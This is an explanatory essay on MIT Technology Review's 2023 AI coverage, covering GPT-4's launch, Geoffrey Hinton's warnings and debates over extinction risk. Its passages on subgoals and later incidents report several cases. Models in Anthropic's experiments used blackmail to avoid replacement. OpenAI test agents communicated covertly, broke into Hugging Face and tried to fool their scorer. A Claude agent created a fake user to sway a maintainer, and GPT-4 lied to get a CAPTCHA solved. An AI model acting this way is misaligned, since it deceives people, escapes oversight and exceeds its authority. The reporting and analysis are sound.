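# MIT Technology Review's AI coverage in 2023: Hinton, extinction risk and the OpenAI crisis

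## What did MIT Technology Review cover in 2023, and how did it report GPT-4?

MIT Technology Review is a magazine about new technologies and their effects on society. It began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899, and the institute still owns it, though the magazine describes its coverage as independent. In 2023 its reporters covered an unusual year in artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released a much stronger model. A founder of the field announced that he now feared the technology, hundreds of researchers and executives warned of human extinction, and OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive within a week.

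Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, wrote most of the articles listed below. He has a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London and previously worked at New Scientist and the BBC, according to his MIT Technology Review author page. Melissa Heikkilä, a senior reporter, previously covered AI policy at Politico, according to her MIT Technology Review biography. She also wrote The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, which is looser and more personal than the articles. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, the issue of 19 June 2023, introduces a longer piece by Heaven and recounts a visit to Meta's Paris office that included champagne on the roof. It closes with a digest of other outlets' news, in which Heikkilä doubts Britain's plan to become a hub of AI regulation.

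The main pieces of the year were these:

- **14 March:** Heaven's report on GPT-4, OpenAI's new model.
- **2 May:** an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Two days later Fortune (2023) was quoting Hinton's remark to the magazine that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would surpass people.
- **June:** Heaven's article on why talk of extinction had spread so fast.
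- **26 October:** a long interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose new concern, as Fortune (2023) summarized it, was how to stop a future superintelligence from going rogue.
- **20 November:** coverage of the crisis at OpenAI, three days after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **Mid-December:** an article on the first results from OpenAI's "superalignment" team.

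### The basic ideas

A neural network is a computer program loosely modeled on the brain. Its many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To learn, the program makes a guess, compares it with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and usually measure a model's size by how many it has.

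A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer and reason in language. After this training, as a Scientific American podcast explained when GPT-4 came out, people test the model and adjust its responses. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters score the model's answers and further training favors the kind that scored well. Heikkilä (2023), in *We are all AI's free data workers*, described the thousands of hours of human labor that go into this method. She oversimplified a little in writing that raters decide whether a response stays in the model's "database", because the scores change the model's weights and it keeps no store of approved answers.

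Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual tasks humans can. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans across most or all fields. Popular accounts often conflate the two. For example, the radio program Science Friday introduced a segment on AGI with Heaven by describing AI that matches or outperforms humans, which covers both. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend, and superalignment is OpenAI's word for aligning superintelligence. Human feedback is an alignment method, but it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

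OpenAI had an unusual structure in 2023. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company beneath it because donations could not cover the computing power it needed. Investors in that company, of which Microsoft became the largest, could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled both organizations, and its duty was to the mission, not to the investors. A handful of directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable startups without consulting its investors.

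### An hour after the announcement

Heikkilä (2023) wrote in the newsletter *How AI experts are using GPT-4* that her colleague got an exclusive preview of the model. The resulting article, Heaven's *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won't say why* (2023), is based on a video call with members of the GPT-4 team an hour after OpenAI announced the model on 14 March.

GPT-4 was multimodal, meaning it accepted pictures as well as text. A user could photograph the contents of a fridge and ask for recipes. Sutskever told Heaven that the model could explain why a meme was funny. On the call, the team had GPT-4 summarize OpenAI's announcement using only words beginning with g, and it succeeded except for two uses of "and". They also had it answer questions about a tax document and give its reasons. Readers could not test the picture-reading themselves because public access was at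 first limited to text.

Heaven asked how much bigger GPT-4 was than its predecessor, and why it was better. Sutskever would not comment. "It's pretty competitive out there," he said. Jakub Pachocki, another developer, said only that the basic formula had hardly changed in years and that the hard part was getting every component right, as in building a spaceship. OpenAI said that GPT-4 was larger than the model behind ChatGPT, but it had been more open about earlier models, disclosing that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

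Heaven concluded that this was OpenAI's most secretive release yet and that it completed the company's transition from nonprofit research lab to for-profit tech firm. Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, supported the point about secrecy, telling him that OpenAI's scientific communication now resembled press releases for products. *Nature*'s news report *GPT-4 is here* (2023) described the same frustration among many researchers. ChatGPT is a possible counterexample, because OpenAI had released it four months earlier with a blog post and no research paper. But it was a new interface to existing technology, while GPT-4 was the successor to models that OpenAI had documented at length.

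The second half of the judgment is accurate about the company's conduct but not its legal form, because the nonprofit board still had full control in March 2023 and used it that November.

In the article, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI praised GPT-4 as the new standard for the field. Heaven wrote that it might be the best multimodal language model yet built, but that it had competitors, whereas GPT-3 had none in 2020. He also warned that it still produced biased, false and hateful text. Despite that day's launch, he quoted Sutskever as saying it would be "highly desirable" for companies to find a process for releasing such models more slowly.

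### What OpenAI's own report disclosed

Heaven wrote that OpenAI was giving away nothing about how it had built GPT-4, which was a slight overstatement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explicitly withholds details of the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It does disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the network design common to nearly all language models, that it learned to predict the next fragment of text from public and licensed data, and that human feedback then shaped its answers.

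The GPT-4 Technical Report is also fairly detailed about safety training. OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a grader, which read a user's request, the model's response and a rubric written by people, then sorted the response into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a harmless answer. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing innocent ones. OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack the model. It reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, a figure Heaven repeated. OpenAI also acknowledged that determined users could still get around the safeguards.

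The most scientific part of the report concerns prediction. Before training had finished, OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would do by extrapolating from much smaller models. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computing used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Because b is negative, the loss falls as computing grows, but never below c, the part of the error that no amount of computing removes. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the resulting curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A similar method, using models with up to a thousandth of the computing, predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. The published graphs show computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out from them how much computing GPT-4 took.

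OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding the rest, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Heaven's article reported only the first. Fortune (2023) reported Sutskever making the second argument that week, saying that as models become more capable of harm, it becomes important to limit information about how companies make them. The argument has some force, because published methods help every other laboratory, including careless ones. But competition better explains why OpenAI withheld the model's size and training budget. A rival would need those figures to plan its spending. A regulator or a worried user could learn something from them about the model's power, but little about how to misuse it. Sutskever was not much more forthcoming about safety. When asked how OpenAI had made the model invent facts less often, he answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate."

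### The exam results

OpenAI did publish many test scores, and these made the headlines. Heaven cited GPT-4's results on the bar exam (the licensing test for American lawyers) and the Biology Olympiad. The full results in the technical report are much more uneven than those two suggest. The percentiles in this selection compare the model with human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
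| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| Biology Olympiad semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
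| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
| Hard programming problems (Leetcode) | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on the tests of essay writing and slightly worse on one school mathematics contest. Its bar exam result is puzzling given the essay scores, since half of that exam is written. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the simulated test, stressed that the model had taken the essays and the practical section as well as the multiple-choice questions.

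Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at MIT, rechecked the figure. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so any ranking depends on the comparison group. The 90th percentile matches score tables from a February sitting in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score well below the usual candidate. The same score of 298 falls at about the 68th percentile against a July sitting.

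Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compares with first-time test takers. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve, took the average (287.6) from official data, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. By this estimate, GPT-4 ranks at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the written part. Among only those who passed, it ranks at roughly the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the written part.

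Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice section and got almost the same result as the original, with about 76% of answers correct. He trusted the essay marks less. The original graders were lawyers untrained in marking this exam, and they had compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland without using the official marking guide. But they had also sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

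GPT-4 still passed despite the dispute, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the most common pass mark. But the dispute considerably weakens the claim that GPT-4 outscored nine in ten aspiring lawyers. Heaven reported that percentile on launch day without qualification, as nearly everyone did, but he followed it with a caution from Wolf that it was hard to judge how impressive the results were without the technical details.

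### How much developers disclose now

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 turned out to be close to normal for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses; large language models are the main kind.) The average score was 37 in the first edition in October 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points in 2025. Among the six companies graded in all three editions, it fell from second place in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

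The year-to-year comparison is rough. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, says that the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and made several stricter, so part of the fall in scores reflects the new questions. Part of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, because companies had begun submitting their own reports to the graders. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed how much computing it used for training in 2024 and then stopped.

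Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data and training computing, two of the items OpenAI withheld in March 2023. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI no points on basic model information, such as size and architecture. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest mark in the index's history, so commercial pressure does not make secrecy inevitable. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so were consistently more open.

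AI companies' disclosure of overlap between training data and test questions has worsened since OpenAI's GPT-4 report. A test score means less if the model saw the questions during training. In 2023, OpenAI checked for this, published the overlap for each exam, and reported the lower of the model's scores with and without the questions it had already seen. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

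## Why did Geoffrey Hinton say he was scared, and have his arguments held up?

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when most of his field thought they were a dead end. In the 1980s he and two colleagues showed that a method called backpropagation could train them well. It works backward from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed to that error. Almost all neural networks are now trained this way. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI was one of his graduate students.

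Heaven visited Hinton at home in north London four days before the news broke that Hinton was leaving Google after a decade. Heaven's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (2023) gives two reasons for leaving. At 75, Hinton felt too old for technical work that meant remembering lots of details. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said. He had no quarrel with the company and said his praise of it would be more credible once he had left. He sounded more remorseful in a New York Times interview, quoted in Fortune (2023), where he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

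On 3 May the two men talked again, this time on stage at EmTech Digital, the magazine's conference. Brown wrote up the conversation for MIT's business school in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

For 40 years Hinton had regarded artificial neural networks as poor imitations of brains, but GPT-4 led him to think they might be something better. He told Heaven it was "as if aliens had landed" and people had not realized because the aliens spoke such good English.

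### Learning

Hinton said the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had no more than a trillion. But he estimated that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times as much as any individual (at EmTech he said a thousand times). On those figures, each connection in the model holds tens of thousands of times as much knowledge as a connection in a brain. Hinton suggested the model may therefore have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

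Connections in a model and in the brain are not really comparable. A model's connection, or weight, is one number that stays fixed once training ends. A synapse in the brain is a living structure whose strength varies with its recent use and the chemistry around it, and the neurons on either side also do some computing. One synapse probably does more than one weight, though nobody has a good way to convert between them. Many of the brain's connections also have jobs other than storing facts, such as seeing and keeping balance. TIME forecast that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years, but by Hinton's own reasoning that number has little significance, since he thought models with a hundredth as many already knew more than a person.

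Knowledge per connection is also only one way to judge a learning algorithm. A 75-year-old has lived about 2.4 billion seconds and has roughly 40,000 brain connections for each of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion fragments of text, or nearly two per weight. The brain therefore has far more connections relative to its experience than the model does. Backpropagation is evidently very good at storing a lot of experience in few connections, but that doesn't show whether it would learn better than a brain if both had only a childhood's worth of words.

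Hinton answered the common complaint that neural networks learn slowly by pointing to few-shot learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from a handful of examples. For instance, a model shown three sentences rewritten in an invented code will rewrite a fourth. Hinton said a person's advantage over a trained model disappears on tasks like that. His own example was that some models can string logical statements into an argument without being directly trained to do so. That example is weak, because the text they learned from is full of arguments.

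Whether this counts as fast depends on whether earlier training is included. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of 20. GPT-3's training text was roughly 225 billion words, around 1,500 times as many. In the usual kind of few-shot learning, the model's weights also don't change. The examples are only in the text the model is reading, so the new skill is gone when the conversation ends. In Hinton's defense, an adult also brings to a new task 20 years of practice and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

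People still learn far more efficiently than machines when all the training is counted. But speed on a new task matters more to the risk of machines overtaking people, because a company pays for the long training once and can then run as many copies as it likes. Hinton accepted that the computing would be expensive. Heaven noted that brains run on "a cup of coffee and a slice of toast" and were still better at driving, learning to walk and imagining the future.

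### Errors as confabulation

Language models also make things up, which many critics take as a sign that they understand nothing. Hinton prefers the psychologists' term, confabulation, and thinks this makes models more like people. People partly rebuild an event each time they recall it, and they fill the gaps with plausible details without noticing. "Confabulation is a signature of human memory," he said. He granted that what people make up is usually more or less right, and thought that computers just needed more practice.

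This is a good answer to the critics' inference, because if made-up details proved a lack of understanding, people would lack it too. But it does not show that models understand, and made-up details are still a problem for users, such as a lawyer whose chatbot has invented a precedent.

### Copying

At EmTech, Hinton said that teaching someone quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process", which identical networks can skip. He asked Heaven to imagine 10,000 of them, each with its own experiences and able to share what it learns instantly with all the others.

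Suppose three copies of a model have a connection whose weight is 0.50. Each copy reads different text and works out how the weight should change to reduce its own errors. The first proposes +0.06, the second −0.02 and the third +0.05. The average is +0.03, so all three copies set the weight to 0.53. With n copies, whose proposed changes are d₁ to dₙ, the rule is

new weight = old weight + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

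The copies do the same for every other weight, which makes them identical again. Each has then learned from text that only the others read. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a stronger connection in one has no exact counterpart in another.

This is the most solid of Hinton's claims, because companies were already training large models this way, across thousands of chips. It is less true of models in use, because a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after release. Its copies can talk to millions of users without permanently learning anything. The company may later train a new version on those conversations, but that takes time.

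Hinton also told the EmTech audience that because models can be copied, "we've got immortality, but it's not for us." If a machine running a model breaks, the model can run again on any other machine that has its weights.

### Subgoals

In Hinton's account, the danger of a system that learns well and copies itself easily comes mainly from subgoals, the intermediate aims it adopts because they help it reach the goal people gave it. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, has to open the door first. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. Hinton's examples were a system getting more energy ("Let's reroute all the electricity to my chips") and making more copies of itself. At EmTech he added control, which he thought an AI would very quickly recognize as useful for everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same argument years earlier,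 but it was new for a founder of the field to think that machines capable of pursuing such subgoals might be close.

LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed that machines would surpass people in every domain, but not that they would dominate people simply because they were smarter. He told Heaven that the smartest humans are not the most dominating, and that politics and business offer plenty of examples. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power, but Hinton's argument does not depend on that claim, because control would be useful even to a machine with a harmless goal. A stronger objection would have been that nobody had yet built a machine that pursued goals with much freedom. The nearest things in May 2023, which Heaven called tiny steps, were experiments such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which connected chatbots to other programs so that they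 could string simple tasks together.

Companies have since built much more capable agents, and some have adopted harmful subgoals. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies, acting as email assistants, resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The firm and the victim were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant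 to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them so that they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but still took part.

This is strong evidence for Hinton's basic mechanism. Nobody told the agents to contact one another or to break into another company, but they did both to get a passing score. They also pooled knowledge much as he had feared, though by writing to one another rather than averaging weights, and the group achieved things that a single agent could not have. But they did not seek electricity or their own survival, and some even risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, or whether the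 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Hinton has used the attack as an example, with some exaggeration. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said the agents had conspired to deceive human researchers. Many agents did look for ways to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always reasoned about tricking the automated scorer, not people.

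Another incident in 2026 did have a human target. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described it that November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude had published malicious code to complete its task, and a maintainer of the software stood in its way. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the agent then created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. In 2023 Hinton had warned the EmTech audience that machines unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

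METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. In all the cases described here, the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and Hugging Face shut its intruders out within days. Hinton fears systems capable enough to prevent people from shutting them out.

### Misuse

Hinton was also afraid of how people would use AI, especially to win wars or manipulate voters. He named Vladimir Putin and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, as "bad actors" who would want it for these purposes. He said Putin would not hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and would not want to micromanage them. This fear is connected to his concern about subgoals, because a commander who wants the most effective machines has a reason to let them decide how to do the job.

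Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported Hinton's more immediate worry that fake text, pictures and videos would flood the internet. Part of this came true quickly. About a month after the interview, DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video that included images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, which fact-checkers at the news agency AFP identified as AI-generated. This kind of misuse doesn't require superintelligence, so Hinton's argument about it would hold even if his other arguments were wrong.

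Misuse calls for different remedies than misalignment. A robot army that obeys Putin is aligned in the ordinary sense, since it does what its user intends, so progress on alignment would not protect anyone from it. Hinton suggested curbing dangerous AI with something like the international ban on chemical weapons. "It wasn't foolproof, but on the whole people don't use chemical weapons," he said. But inspectors can look for chemical plants and stockpiles, while a model's weights would be harder to find because they fit on a few disks.

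### What Bengio and Heaven made of it

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that he had seen no solid argument that risks on Hinton's scale did not exist. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which is reasonable when the possible loss is so large, but it doesn't show how likely that loss is. Bengio also warned that too much fear can paralyze people. His practical concern was that models improve sharply every few months, while laws and treaties take years.

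Hinton was not hopeful about politics either. He had recently watched *Don't Look Up*, a film in which a comet approaches and nobody can agree what to do, and he thought AI was like that. He half-jokingly put his own outlook down to temperament. Asked about the odds of some misfortune, he said, an optimist might answer 5% and a pessimist might call it certain, while a mildly depressed person says about 40% and is usually right. "I'm mildly depressed," he added. "Which is why I'm scared." (Psychologists have had trouble replicating the finding that mildly depressed people judge more accurately.)

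Heaven shared the pessimism about collective action and thought that job losses, inequality, sexism and racism deserved attention. But "I still can't make the jump from large language models to robot overlords," he wrote, and he wondered whether he was simply an optimist. He did not say which step of the argument he doubted. In May 2023 the obvious gap was between a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, and a machine that pursues a goal for days and finds its own way around obstacles. That gap has largely closed. But agents that cheat on tests are still far from machines that nobody can stop, and Heaven's doubt about that step remains reasonable.

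### How Hinton's view has moved

In 2023 Hinton had no plan for dealing with the danger he warned about, and he told the EmTech audience he wished he had a simple solution to push. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this when Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. The same week he called the proposed pause on advanced AI "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported. His one hope was that every country had an incentive to cooperate, because a machine takeover would be bad for all of them.

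By April 2025 Hinton was saying that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, partly because of agents. Nolan (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton compared AI to a pet that is charming until it grows up.

Later that year he began to argue that people could live with smarter machines by giving them "maternal instincts". A baby is much less intelligent than its mother but gets what it needs because she cares about it. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he said in an interview with Zhao (2025). He expected technology executives to dislike the idea because it means giving up the assumption that humans must stay in charge. He also argued that an AI with these instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not choose to stop caring about their children to make their own lives easier.

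This turns the subgoal argument to humanity's advantage, because a system that truly cared about people would have a reason to protect that concern, since losing it would be bad for them. Instilling the concern is the hard part, and Hinton has not explained how to do it. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, while engineers have only training methods such as human feedback. In Toronto in November 2026, he said that using these methods to get answers people like does not ensure that a system pursues the intended goals. The proposal is therefore better as a description of what successful alignment might look like than as a way to achieve it.

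Others objected to the premise. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) described a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or only a tool for prediction. Hinton has also become less sure that the protective instincts would last. In October 2026, he questioned whether they could endure in systems that surpass humans and change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

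Hinton's political demands have become more specific. In September 2026 he briefed US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma reported that he wanted independent evaluators to test models, much as drug regulators check medicines, and that he thought regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. According to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026), he joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was among the experts who briefed European leaders at the summit in November.

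He has become more pessimistic too. When CBS asked him in March 2023 whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable". In Toronto he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and compared humans supervising it to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Later that month Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked whether AI might exterminate mankind. Hinton replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that." Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down, despite his steering-wheel comparison two months earlier. Hinton still thinks people could do a lot to prevent the worst, but he also thinks they are putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence.

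## Why did warnings of human extinction spread, and were the critics right?

Hinton's interview appeared between two public appeals that brought the dangers of AI to a much wider audience. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. It is dated 22 March and came out a week later. The signatories asked every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

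Bengio signed the letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, were also early signatories. No major laboratory paused, although the Future of Life Institute had explained two days after the letter's release, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did not want to stop other AI research or the use of products already on the market.

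The Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, published the second appeal on 30 May, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the California congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

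Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Heaven that "existential risk" would have made the statement a Rorschach test, because people read so many things into the phrase. He wanted to make clear that the statement was not about damage to the economy. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he also kept the text short because he thought a list of 30 possible remedies would dilute the message, and the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Specifying only the outcome helped the statement attract Altman and Hassabis, who had not signed the earlier letter. That letter would have required their laboratories to stop work.

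### Why the idea caught on

Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), published that June under the same title as Heikkilä's newsletter, mainly explains why so many people had started to believe this. Alarm had followed excitement about AI before. Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Musk gave warnings after neural networks won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and began beating champions at Go in 2015. None of them was an AI expert, whereas the warnings in 2023 came from people who had built the technology.

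ChatGPT had also shown the public what AI could do. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, told Heaven that people saw one sudden jump in ability as a sign of more to come. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, said that a program that talks like a person seems human, which misleads people into assuming that it could do all sorts of other things.

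### From possible to probable

For the argument behind the fear, Heaven turned to Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had signed the statement. It has three premises:

1. It is possible that people will build a superintelligent machine, able to outsmart every other intelligence.
2. It is possible that people will not be able to control it.
3. It is possible that it will do things people do not want.

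Heaven concluded that people could build a machine that does unwanted things, up to and including killing everyone, and that nobody could stop. (He dated the paper to 2017 and credited Vold alone. The published chapter is by Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*)

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because things that are possible separately may be impossible together. A tossed coin may land heads or tails, but it cannot land both. The argument works if each premise builds on the one before, so that people might build the machine, might then fail to control it, and the machine might then act against them. Even then, it shows only that the chance of disaster is above zero, which is also true of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth next year.

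To get a probability, each step needs a number. The argument also needs a further step, because a machine can do plenty of unwanted things without killing everyone:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(uncontrolled, if built) × P(harmful, if uncontrolled) × P(everyone dies, if harmful)

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance gets about a 6% chance of extinction. At 90% per step the result is about 66%, and at 10% it is one in 10,000. People can therefore accept all of Vold's premises and still disagree about whether extinction is the world's most urgent problem or hardly worth discussing. They also need to agree on a time period, and the formula covers only one route to extinction.

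In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sides with those worried about extinction, tries to show that the steps are more than possible. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so engineers can probably surpass that intelligence, perhaps within years. He also argues that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that few possible goals put human welfare first. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had objected that such a machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that it need not share the human values behind that judgment. This is a good reply, but he too concludes only that the machine "may" develop dangerous goals. Heaven quoted Vold herself as calling estimates of how or when such events might occur "subjective and not empirically verifiable".

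### Disaster without a superintelligence

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at Berkeley who both signed the statement, thought the usual picture of one rogue machine was too narrow. *TASRA*, their 2023 paper, sorts large-scale harms by who is responsible: nobody in particular, developers who expected little effect, developers who expected a good effect, developers who knew of the harm and did not care, criminals, or states.

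Their most striking story, the "production web", begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that companies automate their managers and then nearly everyone else, and those that keep human workers lose to cheaper rivals. Automated mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies begin to trade mostly with one another. Eventually they can run without people, who by then depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep pursuing profit and growth, as they learned from human executives, and use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

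No single machine in this story has to be smarter than everyone or want to harm anyone. But the machines together can do almost any human job, so the story still depends on something close to AGI. People would also have years to intervene. Critch and Russell reply that people built the fossil fuel industry too, and have found it very hard to shut down or even regulate.

Heaven described the paper as a taxonomy of existential risks, which overstates it. One of his examples, a chatbot that persuades huge numbers of young people to leave college or their jobs, causes unemployment but no deaths in the original story. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell's categories do not explicitly cover the killing of everyone. But Critch had already argued, with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*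 (2020), that AI could threaten humanity's existence before reaching human level.

### Is there any evidence?

Whittaker told Heaven there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose a risk of human extinction, and compared the belief to religious fervor. Nobody can have direct evidence of extinction before it happens, so her objection would apply equally to a real danger. The fair test is whether there is evidence for the steps that would lead to extinction.

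Whittaker's comparison was already too strong by that test. No machine in 1950 could hold a conversation, whereas GPT-4, in tests before its release, told a hired worker that it was visually impaired to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The evidence about behavior is much better now, above all from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but there is still little evidence on whether a machine could defeat every human attempt to stop it. Such incidents have not persuaded some skeptics, including Jerry Kaplan, whom Lehmann (2026) interviewed in October for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

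Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google's AI lab, partly changed his mind. In 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told Heaven that he was "keeping an open mind" and speaking to people to learn more, because rapid progress had made scientists rethink the risks. He expected AI to cause massive problems, but added, "I still struggle to see how AI can lead to our extinction." His Mars comparison had been about timing, but by 2023 he was asking how AI could cause extinction. The production web is one attempt to answer that question.

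### Does it distract from present harms?

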